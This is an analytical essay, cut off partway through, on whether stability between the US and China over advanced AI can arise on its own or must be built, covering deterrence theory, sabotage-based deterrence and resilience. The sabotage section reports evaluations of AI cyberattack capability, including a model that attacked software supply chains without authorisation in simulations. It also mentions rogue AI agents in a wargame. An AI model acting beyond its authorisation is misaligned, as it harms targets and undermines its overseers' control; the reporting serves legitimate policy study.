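# Stability between great powers over advanced AI: whether it can arise without agreement or must be built

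## What stability without trust means

The United States and China are both developing artificial intelligence (AI), and each fears that the other could use it to dominate it. They most fear artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across most cognitive work, and superintelligence, which would far exceed them. A state that reached either one well before its rival might gain a permanent military and economic lead. Each government could promise to hold back, but neither has much reason to trust the other's promise, and no higher authority exists to enforce it.

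The two states may therefore race without restraint, giving up safety work to save time. Or one may attack the other, or the other's AI projects, before its own position gets worse. Some analysts expect stability to grow out of each side's self-interest, as many people believe nuclear deterrence did. Others think governments will have to build it deliberately, through the arrangement of their forces, agreed limits and inspection.

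### Equilibrium and stability

In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no side gains by changing its own choice alone. It can be bad for everyone. Two states racing at full speed are in equilibrium if each would do worse by slowing down alone, even if both would prefer that they both slow down.

Nuclear strategists added a distinction from physics between a stable equilibrium, which recovers after a disturbance, and an unstable one, which quickly collapses. Thomas Schelling, an economist and a founder of deterrence theory, recalled it in the foreword to Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013). In the 1950s the American retaliatory force might not have survived a surprise attack. Deterrence could therefore hold on an ordinary day but collapse in a crisis, because each side would see an advantage in striking first.

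This worry led to the usual two-part definition of strategic stability. *Revisiting Strategic Stability* (Kurita) applies it to nuclear-armed adversaries, under which neither has an incentive to strike first in a crisis or to expand its nuclear arms. *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (Acton, 2013) counts only incentives that come from fear of the other side's first strike, and treats the two parts as one phenomenon on different timescales. A state with that fear can fire within minutes or hours, raise its alert level within a day or two, move existing weapons within months, and build a larger arsenal within years. China raised its alert level in October 1969 when its defence minister, Lin Biao, feared an imminent Soviet nuclear attack. Nikita Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly because he had learned that the United States had examined a plan for a first strike.

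The definition has to be wider for rivals in AI, because an attack on a data centre could be computer sabotage or a conventional missile strike. Christopher Ford, a former American official, already uses the term more broadly in New Paradigms Forum's *Strategic Stability and the Global Race for Technology Leadership*, where he compares strategic stability to a Nash equilibrium among the great powers over any use of force against each other. Applied to AI, stability means that neither rival has an incentive to attack in a crisis or to race in peacetime.

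The motive for attack may also differ from the one Schelling studied, which was fear of an imminent attack. A government watching its rival approach superintelligence might expect no attack this month but still expect to be helpless in two years. If it attacks now because it expects to be worse off later, the attack is preventive. Karl Mueller argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, that belief is enough to cause a preventive attack. James Fearon argues in the same collection that AGI will not allow a reliable disarming strike on a well-prepared nuclear power, because the attacker cannot test such an operation in the real world and the defender can use decoys, randomise its movements and keep systems off networks. If Fearon is right, some of the danger lies in leaders believing otherwise, and a rival's actual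 weakness would matter less than how weak its government thinks it is.

Critics of the concept object that wars start over politics and that the technical features of weapons seldom decide the matter. Acton accepts this, and claims only that if relations break down for some other reason, it is better that neither side feels pressure to attack out of fear. Stability in this sense is compatible with bitter rivalry. By Acton's account, many Chinese writers on the subject treat balance and symmetry as integral to strategic stability, and so doubt that the classic theory applies directly to a stronger United States and a weaker China. The same doubt applies to the simple models below, which assume two equal players.

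### The security dilemma

Two states that want only to be safe can still end up in a race, because many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make others less safe, and they respond (Jervis 1978, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*). Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy of that size could also raid another country's coast, cut its trade and isolate its colonies, whatever the British intended. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British saw it as a threat and often overlooked that their own navy had long threatened German trade and colonies.

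AI makes this problem worse because its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that the two are often functionally identical. A rival who sees a large new computing cluster cannot tell from the building what it is for.

Jervis adds that even a correct judgement of another state's intentions may not stay correct. Leaders cannot bind their successors, and new opportunities can change the leaders' own minds. Governments can also fail to consider restraint. He cites a 1903 British army memorandum on railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It compared the results if only Britain built, if only Russia built and if both built, but left out the case in which neither did, and concluded in favour of building.

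### Trust and the cost of misplaced restraint

The political scientist Andrew Kydd defines trust as one state's estimate of the probability that the other prefers mutual restraint to exploiting restraint. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out his model with two types of state. A benign state prefers to join in the other's restraint, while a hostile state prefers to exploit it. Each state knows its own type but has to guess the other's.

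Two benign states are in a stag hunt, a game named after a story in Rousseau. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one may still leave for fear that another will. Two hostile states are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated than if both defected.

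A small example shows how much trust is needed for restraint. Suppose two states each choose, once and at the same time, whether to restrain their AI development or race. The figures are payoffs to one state, and the rival faces the same payoffs.

| Own choice | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

This is a stag hunt. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium because a state that broke away from it would fall from 4 to 3, and so is mutual racing, because a state that stopped alone would fall from 2 to 0. Let *p* be the probability a state assigns to its rival's restraint. The expected payoff is then 4*p* for restraint and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, for racing. Restraint is at least as good as racing only if *p* is at least two-thirds. A state that thinks its rival 60 per cent likely to hold back will therefore race, even though mutual restraint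 is the outcome it most prefers.

The two-thirds threshold applies to the likelihood that the rival will show restraint, while trust is the belief that the rival is benign. Because a hostile rival will race in any case, trust below two-thirds rules restraint out. Trust above two-thirds may still not be enough, because even a benign rival must believe that restraint is safe for it.

If the worst payoff, restraint while the rival races, rises from 0 to 1, restraint is worth 1 + 3*p*, racing is still worth 2 + *p*, and the threshold drops to one half. The state can now hold back at odds it would earlier have refused because it is better able to survive a mistake, even though neither side has become more trustworthy. Making mistakes easier to survive is the main way design can replace trust.

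Jervis thought that the harm a state would suffer if exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. He compares Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, protected by the sea, could wait until an aggressor had made its intentions clear. Austria, among strong neighbours, would have been in grave danger by then, so it claimed a right to interfere in other states' affairs. When the potential harm is small enough, Jervis observes, states no longer have to choose at the same time, because one can wait to see what the other does and then respond. This makes timing very important for AI. If a rival attempts a breakout, a sudden or secret advance beyond an agreed or tacit limit, the other state has a response window in which to act before the breakout succeeds. A long window lets that state respond to what it has seen the rival do instead of acting on a guess.

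A state that becomes invulnerable by being much stronger than everyone else can also exploit them, and they will arm in response. Jervis preferred a situation in which a state loses little if the other cheats but a great deal if cooperation ends. Protection that a state cannot use against others comes closer to this than a large lead does.

If racing alone yields 5 instead of 3, the example becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A state does better by racing whether its rival restrains itself (5 against 4) or races (2 against 0). In a single round, no level of trust, not even certainty that the rival will hold back, makes restraint the better choice. Raising the worst payoff from 0 to 1 does not help, since 2 is still more than 1.

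Something has to reduce the reward for racing alone. Suppose a restrained state has an even chance of discovering its rival's breakout in time to catch up, in which case both get the mutual-racing payoff of 2. Racing alone is then worth the average of 5 and 2, which is 3.5, and restraint against a racer is worth the average of 0 and 2, which is 1. The game is a stag hunt again, with a threshold of two-thirds. If the chance of discovery were below one in three, it would still be a prisoner's dilemma. Verification, which means collecting and judging evidence on whether a party keeps its commitments, can therefore make restraint rational for a state that would cheat if it could do so undetected. The prospect of many future rounds can have a similar effect.

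Whether the AGI race is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma depends on quantities that nobody can yet measure. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose a baseline or an accelerated programme, and assume that exactly one will reach AGI first. The first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first; a country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, *x*. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c*, which represents catastrophic risks such as loss of control over the system. Accelerating against a cautious rival brings an advantage of (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). When this exceeds *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When it is smaller than *c*, the game is a stag hunt, in which mutual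 caution and mutual acceleration are both equilibria.

Their payoffs also yield a trust threshold. Caution is the better choice if the rival is cautious with a probability of at least (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)/*c*. With *A* at 10, *B* at 2 and *x* at one quarter, the advantage from accelerating is 2. A shared cost *c* of 3 then gives a threshold of two-thirds, and a shared cost of 4 lowers it to one half. Governments that became more afraid of the technology would therefore need less confidence in each other to choose caution.

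The result is sensitive to the loser's payoff, *B*. Abraham and colleagues make it positive because the loser can also adopt AGI once the technology spreads. A government that expects subjugation would put it far below zero. If *B* is −10 and everything else is unchanged, the advantage from accelerating rises to 5, and a shared loss of 3 or 4 no longer deters either country. The model also assumes that both countries see the risks the same way, which may well not be true of the United States and China.

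States could try to raise trust. In Kydd's theory, benign states can always find a first step small enough to risk but large enough that a hostile state would refuse to take it, however suspicious they are at first. Yoder and Haynes tested this with laboratory subjects. Signals worked in the direction Kydd predicted, but the subjects cooperated significantly less often than the model implied, and low initial trust made cooperation considerably harder to reach. Experimental subjects are a weak guide to governments, but the result is a reason to look for arrangements that work at the existing level of trust.

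### From emergent to engineered

An emergent equilibrium is a stable pattern that arises from each side's separate choices, without a negotiated agreement. An engineered equilibrium is one that somebody deliberately created. Most real arrangements lie somewhere between the two.

Mutual vulnerability comes closest to arising without being deliberately built. Two states build weapons for their own reasons, find that each can ruin the other, and become careful. Tacit limits need a little more coordination. The rivals use actions and signals, without formal negotiation, to settle on a limit that both observe, which strategists call tacit bargaining.

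Schelling's account of the Cold War begins with force posture, which one side can design alone. In 1957, twelve years into the nuclear age, an official American committee first identified the survival of the retaliatory force as the condition on which deterrence depended. The United States then kept part of its bomber force in the air at all times, gave up missiles that could take longer to fuel than an incoming missile took to arrive, and put new ones in hardened silos and on submarines. The aim was a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate even after a surprise attack. None of this required Soviet consent. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, even told the Senate that he was pleased to see the Soviets protecting their own forces, because he thought they would consider attacking only if they believed themselves vulnerable.

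Crisis channels, such as the direct line that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963, require both sides to agree but limit no weapons. Treaties with inspections are the most deliberately built form of stability. Schelling credits concern about stability with producing the treaty that banned defences against ballistic missiles, and by June 1990 the two governments had made stability an explicit aim. The *Soviet-United States Joint Statement* (1990) committed them to seek agreements that would make forces more survivable and remove incentives for a nuclear first strike.

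Schelling remembered stability as a goal that both sides shared. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* describes a more mixed history, in which the United States pursued both nuclear coercion and stability, and Schelling himself advocated both. Even so, the American measures complicate the belief that nuclear deterrence remained stable without deliberate effort. Mutual vulnerability may have arisen without a plan, but people deliberately made it less fragile, and did much of that work before any treaty. A state can engineer stability without an agreement, so doubts about negotiation are not enough to show that stability must arise on its own.

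Three positions on AI differ over where on this range a stable relation can be found. Proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) think deterrence will arise by itself, because each power can sabotage the other's AI projects and a bid for dominance would therefore fail. Advocates of resilience want each state to make itself hard to disarm or ruin, so that it can tolerate a rival's progress without threats of sabotage or a treaty. Advocates of negotiation think the rewards of cheating are too large and the time to respond too short for either approach, and that only agreed limits with inspection and penalties will last.

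## The case that deterrence arises by itself

The best-known argument that stability will arise without an agreement rests on how easily one great power could wreck another's AI project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, calls the resulting deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which a nuclear attack would also destroy the attacker.

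### Why sabotage would be the default

The argument starts with rivals' fear of a state that has sole control of superintelligence. Such a state could set vast numbers of superhuman scientists and engineers to work on weapons. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) think the speed at which it could invent and field new weapons is more dangerous than any single weapon. It might also find a way to counter its rivals' nuclear forces. The system would threaten rivals' survival whether the state kept control of it or lost it, and a promise of peaceful use would do little to reassure them because nobody could enforce it afterwards.

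Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the bid for dominance to come through what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research and development without human researchers. A lead of a few months might then become decisive, because the leader could make years' worth of ordinary progress in that time.

Great powers already have the means to sabotage each other's AI projects. Frontier AI development depends on billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres that are too large and give off too much heat to put underground easily. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most AI companies is lax and that the supply chain for the best chips is fragile enough for a powerful state to block it for months or years. A state could protect all of this, but doing so would take time and slow its own project.

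Hendrycks and colleagues describe a range of responses to a rival's attempt at an AI monopoly, escalating from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres or their power supply. The milder responses would require little change of policy, since intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology. Because states already have both the motive and the means, Hendrycks and colleagues regard mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) as the default condition between AI powers. In their view, a state that understood this would not attempt a monopoly, because it would expect to fail.

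### How much of it has to be built

The same writers do not think this default is safe if states leave it alone. They want governments to make the escalation ladder clear in advance, tie sabotage to concrete national security interests, and hold talks on which AI activities would provoke it. They want data centres built far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They ask states not to harden AI projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation, and propose transparency and verification, including AI-assisted inspections of data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja call the situation without such measures "unstructured preemption". They write that a minimal form of MAIM needs no new treaty, but that the more stable forms include verification and enforcement.

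So a reason to sabotage and some ability to do it arise by themselves. A stable pattern requires more, and most of the measures that would produce one are deliberate and need both sides to cooperate.

The request that states not harden their data centres is the most difficult to reconcile with an equilibrium that arises by itself. A state that quietly protected its data centres would be harder to sabotage while its rival stayed exposed, so it may well gain by acting alone. Hardening costs money, causes delay and risks alarming the rival, but these drawbacks won't necessarily outweigh the benefit. MAIM requires each side to leave what it values most vulnerable to the other, whereas nuclear deterrence encouraged states to protect their forces, which McNamara welcomed even in the Soviet Union.

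One defender of MAIM, replying under Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, granted that nuclear deterrence is a much more stable form of mutual vulnerability. The same reply urged states to keep AI projects vulnerable even if technology makes them smaller, more dispersed or easier to protect, which would mean engineering an equilibrium.

The better defence of the word "default" is that deterrence arises first and states then build verification on top of it. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that governments will not rush into inspections without a strong reason, and that the prospect of sabotage gives them one. A wary state would also refuse a voluntary halt unless it could detect and stop violations, which spying and sabotage would let it do. This order is plausible, but it requires the initial period of deterrence to last, without a war, until states have built verification.

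### The argument as premises

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), separates the claim that MAIM will happen from the claim that it should. For the prediction, Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, takes the United States as the leader and China as the potential saboteur, and reduces the argument to three premises:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
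2. If China expects this, it will attack American AI development, enough to delay it by at least six months.
3. If it does, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

If all three hold, the United States will not develop superintelligence on its own. The roles could be reversed. Delaney thinks Russia might have more reason than China to attack, since it cannot otherwise compete in AI.

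Delaney gives the first premise a probability of about 70 per cent. The case for it is that an intelligence recursion could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one, and China's spies could see it coming if it took months or years. The case against it is that the danger to China depends on the gap between the two states rather than the date on which one of them crosses a line, so China would have much less to fear if it could stay close behind or steal the files that contain a trained model. Influential people in China have also been more sceptical than their American counterparts that the present kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the American research organisation RAND, expects progress to be gradual and uneven across fields. He adds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that, by most accounts, Chinese experts do not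 see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching.

Nuclear weapons complicate the premise further. If China's arsenal can survive whatever an early superintelligence does to it, as Fearon expects of a well-prepared nuclear power, China keeps a last defence and has less reason to sabotage American AI. If the arsenal cannot survive, China has a far stronger reason to sabotage American AI, but doing so is also more dangerous because China loses its main means of deterring an American response.

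### Whether a rival would strike

As a rough rule, sabotage is worth the risk to the weaker state if *s* × *q* × *L* is greater than *e* × *W*, where *q* is the probability that the leader will achieve dominance if left alone, *L* is the loss this would mean, *s* is the chance that sabotage prevents it, *e* is the chance that sabotage leads to nuclear war, and *W* is the loss from such a war. Suppose a government thinks subjugation is half as bad as nuclear war, believes its rival has a 40 per cent chance of achieving dominance, and gives sabotage an even chance of working. It should then accept a risk of nuclear war of up to 10 per cent. If it thinks the rival has only a 10 per cent chance of succeeding, the acceptable risk falls to 2.5 per cent.

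The figures are invented, but the rule helps explain why some threats on the escalation ladder are much more credible than others. A covert cyberattack carries little risk of war but may achieve little, while a missile strike on data centres might achieve more at a far greater risk of war.

In March 2025 Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr, writing for RAND, argued that the threat of sabotage is not credible. Mazarr has since repeated the argument, saying that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also doubts that intelligence on the rival's progress could ever be good enough to justify starting a war. Wildeford and Delaney add that the targeted country can deter the sabotage. The American nuclear posture review of 2018, for example, left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging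 cyberattack.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states need not begin with missiles. Espionage and cyberattack are routine, and each small escalation would show more resolve. They also expect attitudes to change. Deterrence by mutual destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, and once officials grasp what superintelligence could do, they may regard a bid for it as an act of war. These arguments make threats of espionage and cyberattack believable, but they do less for threats of more severe attacks, such as missile strikes, which matter most if cyberattacks cause only short delays.

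The RAND writers object that there is no clear point at which a state should attack, because AI improves in steps, none as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. Delaney describes how the leader could exploit this through salami tactics, adding computing power in increments too small for any one to seem worth a war. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists seven conditions for deterrence, including that nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing the red line, and that the deterring state can monitor the line and communicate it clearly. MIRI does not think MAIM meets all seven yet.

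Hendrycks and Khoja place the red line at a large fleet of AI systems engineering the next generation of AI with full autonomy. They add that deterrence often works without a precise line. No rival has brought down the American power grid by cyberattack, although the United States has never said exactly how it would respond.

The example supports their general point about ambiguity, but it helps the state under threat of sabotage at least as much. The warning that protects the grid could also cover an attack on the power supply of American data centres. The proposed line has a different weakness. Research is automated gradually, and a company that keeps a few people nominally in charge could claim not to have crossed the line. Outsiders may also be unable to tell whether it has, a problem that AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* treats as MAIM's central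 weakness.

### The record of preventive attack

Governments have several times considered attacking a rival's weapons programme, as the United States did with China's. In July 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy Averell Harriman sound out Khrushchev on action to keep China from getting the bomb, but Khrushchev showed no interest. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers concluded that they would rather let China test a weapon than make an unprovoked attack on its nuclear sites. China exploded its first bomb the following month.

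China was then much weaker than the United States and had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, yet the Americans held back. This is evidence against the claim that great powers will strike to stop a dangerous rival, but it is weak evidence, because a State Department study had concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not greatly change the balance of power. A government that expected subjugation might have chosen differently. Johnson's advisers were also willing to look closely at hitting the nuclear sites if fighting with China broke out for some other reason. Delaney similarly argues that attacks on American AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already at war over Taiwan.

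By 1969 China had a small nuclear arsenal. After deadly clashes on the Sino-Soviet border that March, Soviet officials hinted that Moscow might attack Chinese nuclear facilities, and in August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react. The Soviet Union never attacked. Its threats probably helped bring China to border talks that autumn, but China kept its weapons, and fear of an attack led to Lin Biao's alert in October, which made the crisis more dangerous.

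In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had not yet started up. The target was a single site, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons and was already at war with Iran, so it had little means of retaliating. Iraq then put more effort into a secret programme to enrich uranium, and inspectors discovered its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. Historians still argue over whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Iraq try harder to get one.

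Stuxnet, a computer worm that researchers identified in 2010, comes closest to the sabotage that MAIM's defenders have in mind. It disabled roughly a thousand centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz by changing their speed while the control system displayed normal readings. Iran replaced them within months. Most experts attribute the worm to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially admitted to it. The attack shows that a state can sabotage a closely guarded programme without starting a war, but the delay was short and the target was a country without nuclear weapons.

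In both cases where an attack went ahead, the target was a weaker state without nuclear weapons. The same is true of Hendrycks and Khoja's analogy for MAIM, the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme. When the target was a great power, states deliberated and made threats but did not attack. Four cases are too few to settle the matter, and none of them involved a programme that was expected to give its owner complete dominance.

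Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something ostensibly harmless. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not eliminate the programme. But they point to the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war to prevent a shift it thought intolerable. They think a state might do so again if a rival's AI were plainly improving itself very quickly. However, aerial photographs showed the missiles in Cuba, and the crisis ended in a bargain.

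The state that is ahead may be the one that attacks. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) compares three scenarios and judges the absolute probability of preventive war to be low, but considers a state more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. MAIM is meant to stop a monopoly before it forms, so it offers little protection against a leading state that decides to cripple all other states' projects.

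### Sabotage with the help of AI

Stuxnet took years of planning, but AI models may now be reducing the labour such an attack requires. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to compromise, Claude Mythos Preview was the first to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber capabilities of leading models were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, and later models exceeded that pace, as The Decoder reported in *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

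The improvement continued with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Some of the tests run by the security company Irregular require models to find unreported flaws in real software and hardware. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model's success rate on these tasks was 63 per cent at the easy level, up from 14 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39 per cent at the hard level, up from 17. Neither model solved any task at the highest level. On separate tests that require a full attack, from planning to recovery after mistakes, the average rose from 27 to 59 per cent.

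These results make the lower rungs of the ladder more credible, because a state could attempt more intrusions with fewer experts. In the rough rule, this raises *s*, though it is harder to say by how much. AISI notes that its simulated networks have lacked the active defenders and defensive tools of a well-protected organisation. After breaking in, an attacker must also do damage that takes months to repair, and a company with good backups may recover sooner. The state with the strongest motive for sabotage is the one that has fallen behind, so its rival's models would be better than its own at finding and repairing the same flaws.

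The new capabilities also make attacks harder to attribute. Wildeford and Delaney expect advanced AI to imitate the coding style and habits of another country's hackers. More groups are also becoming capable of serious attacks. In tests run before the latest jumps in capability, AISI found that models anyone can download trailed the leading ones by less than the six to ten months it had measured in 2025. A government might also need to determine whether any human ordered the attack. In September 2026, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra attacked software supply chains without authorisation more often in simulations than OpenAI's previous models had. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants playing the president's senior security advisers had to respond to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and attribution emerged as a key need.

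Hendrycks and Khoja say that sabotage can deter a state even if the saboteur is never identified, since the prospect of losing a project is a deterrent regardless of who causes the loss. They are partly right, because a project that keeps failing is a bad investment even if nobody knows why. Deniability also makes an attack more likely by lowering the saboteur's risk of retaliation.

But MAIM's proponents also want each step up the escalation ladder to show the rival which activity to stop. An anonymous attack cannot do this, because the target has to guess who was responsible. It may blame a crashed training run on its own engineers, or retaliate against a country that did nothing. Better, less traceable cyber weapons would therefore make MAIM more effective at delaying projects but less effective at setting limits on them.

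### Whether the leader would back down

Even successful sabotage produces stability only if the leading country then gives up the race. Delaney thinks the American public cares far more about avoiding a nuclear war than about dominance, and that a settlement in which both countries remain strong would still meet most American aims. China could make such a settlement easier to accept by restraining its own AI development. But the United States might not believe China's threat, since China has issued many "final warnings" and followed them with little action, or American leaders might fear looking weak. The United States could also move its AI work to hardened or scattered sites and continue.

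Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr doubt that the threat of attack gives a state much reason to stop. A government would lose its programme whether it halted the work or continued and was attacked. If the two losses are about equal, it may as well keep racing and hope to avoid an attack. The incentive to race is even stronger if moving faster would make the state safer. Mazarr points out that a state which reached superintelligence before the attack came could prevent it.

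Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a state determined to race. That state would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They also think the threat would discourage it from using the riskiest methods, such as full recursion. These effects slow a race, but the threat might also make the race more secretive, because the cheapest protection against sabotage is to hide the work.

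The deepest of the RAND writers' objections concerns the comparison with nuclear deterrence, which rested on retaliation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the difference a mathematical form. Suppose a nuclear first strike has a probability π of disarming the enemy. If it succeeds, the attacker gains a prize *V*. If it fails, the attacker suffers destruction *D*. The attack costs *I* in either case, and waiting costs nothing, because the status quo is survivable. The attack then pays only if

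*V* > [*I* + (1 − π)*D*] / π

With *I* at 1 and *D* at 100, a strike with a 90 per cent chance of success is worthwhile if the prize exceeds about 12, but at a 10 per cent chance the prize must exceed 910. A secure second strike pushes π towards zero, so no realistic prize would justify a strike, and both sides can safely wait.

In the paper's model of an AGI race, the winner dominates completely and the loser cannot strike back. If the winner's system escapes control, both are ruined. Waiting is therefore unsafe, and states lose the reason nuclear powers had to be patient. This supports the claim that a rival would be tempted to sabotage the leader, but it also suggests that the rival would be tempted to act early, on poor information. Mazarr quotes the RAND essay's warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" and argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended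 on neither side being able to profit from a first strike. Mazarr and Mueller have each since proposed strategies based on resilience, Mueller with David Frelinger in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026).

Hendrycks and Khoja do not dispute the difference. They write that MAIM rests on pre-emption, so critics are wrong to judge it by the standards of retaliation. They also give it a more modest goal than that of nuclear deterrence. It is meant to hold off a dangerous race for some years, until states can move to something they can verify. They blame the hair trigger on the race to superintelligence itself, which would bring poor information and sudden breakthroughs with or without MAIM.

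A threat to sabotage a rival's AI project can deter without any retaliation. But a state that relies on sabotage has to act on a forecast of what the project will become, whereas a nuclear power can wait until an attack has happened. If the danger comes from the race, the case for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on the measures meant to reduce that danger, and governments have yet to adopt most of them.

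Delaney gives the second and third premises a probability of about 60 per cent each, assuming the earlier ones hold. Combined with 70 per cent for the first, this gives about a 25 per cent chance that sabotage or the threat of it will delay American AI development by at least six months. The figures are one analyst's judgement, but each premise would need a probability of nearly 80 per cent for the whole argument to be more likely than not. A six-month delay is also a lenient test of an equilibrium. Delaney adds that a MAIM regime could last for years only if verification were good enough that neither side feared a secret breakout by the other.

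## The case for resilience instead of threats or treaties

A state that expected to survive its rival's success in AI could wait rather than act on a forecast. Advocates of resilience want states to reach that position, mostly through measures they can take without anyone else's consent.

### What AI would have to overcome

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that a state whose nuclear weapons can destroy some of an attacker's cities remains dangerous to invade, whatever AI the attacker has. Following Schelling, he thinks the size of the explosion matters less than the ability to hit an enemy's population without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, it would have needed a powerful ally to deter a determined great power. It no longer does, and the United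 States, with thousands more warheads, has been unable to make it stop developing its own.

Fearon compares great-power wars before the nuclear age to wrestling matches, which depend on size, strength and skill. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. How much each side cares about the outcome then matters at least as much as its strength. On this view, AI could make a country far richer and its drones far deadlier without letting it march on a nuclear-armed rival's capital.

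To escape its rival's nuclear deterrent, a state would need either a first strike that reliably disarmed the rival or a nearly perfect defence. If the state's AI tried to break into the network that controls the rival's nuclear forces, the rival could isolate that network more strictly from all outside networks and protect the remaining radio links with encryption and printed tables of random codes. Even a successful intrusion would probably disable the network only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

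AI might also find submarines and mobile launchers by combining data from many sensors. The defender could then use more decoys and choose its movements at random, so that no intelligence could predict them without more information. If missile submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, they could move to Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, an idea Fearon credits to Andrew Lim.

The attacker would also have to trust a plan that it had never been able to test. Suppose the defender has 200 nuclear launchers, and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the rest. Two will survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all is only about 13 per cent. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, the attacker would need about a 99.97 per cent chance of destroying each launcher. The figures are invented and real failures would not be independent, but no exercise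 could establish that kind of reliability against a real enemy.

Fearon considers perfect missile defence even harder. Some missiles can change course unpredictably, and decoys are cheap. A shield that stopped every missile would still leave other routes, such as undersea drones released near a port or small bombs smuggled in like drugs. Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields. Russia is developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

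He concedes that he is "not sure what could be done" if an AI system could brainwash or blackmail the country's leaders or the people who control its nuclear weapons, and adds that those weapons might then be among the lesser problems. He regards mind control on a large scale as fanciful, and complains that people cannot sensibly discuss policy if they may imagine any ability that physics allows. The complaint is fair, but an AI system could still do harm with a much more modest ability, such as finding and blackmailing a few well-placed officers, which spy services already attempt.

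Some of the countermeasures are themselves dangerous. A bomb hidden in a rival's city, or a missile that needs no contact with its commanders after launch, makes retaliation more certain but also makes an accident more likely. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a Soviet system designed to bypass the normal chain of command if a nuclear strike cuts off the leadership. North Korea announced in 2022 that it would launch nuclear weapons automatically if an attack endangered its command system.

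The same essay predicts that AI will help those who hide nuclear forces as much as those who look for them. Underwater drones could imitate a missile submarine's signature, for example. Any lead in this contest may be brief and hard to measure, and that uncertainty might discourage a first strike or drive states to build more weapons and spy more aggressively.

Fearon's argument applies to the safety of a nuclear state's core territory and little else. He accepts that better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He also accepts that if only one side had AI able to find every weakness in the other's military networks, that side's conventional forces might gain a large advantage, at least for a while. So even a government that is safe from conquest could have a lot to lose.

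### Strategies for absorbing a rival's advance

Mazarr applies the logic of survival to much more than nuclear forces, in a proposal he calls Resilient Equilibrium. It has four elements:

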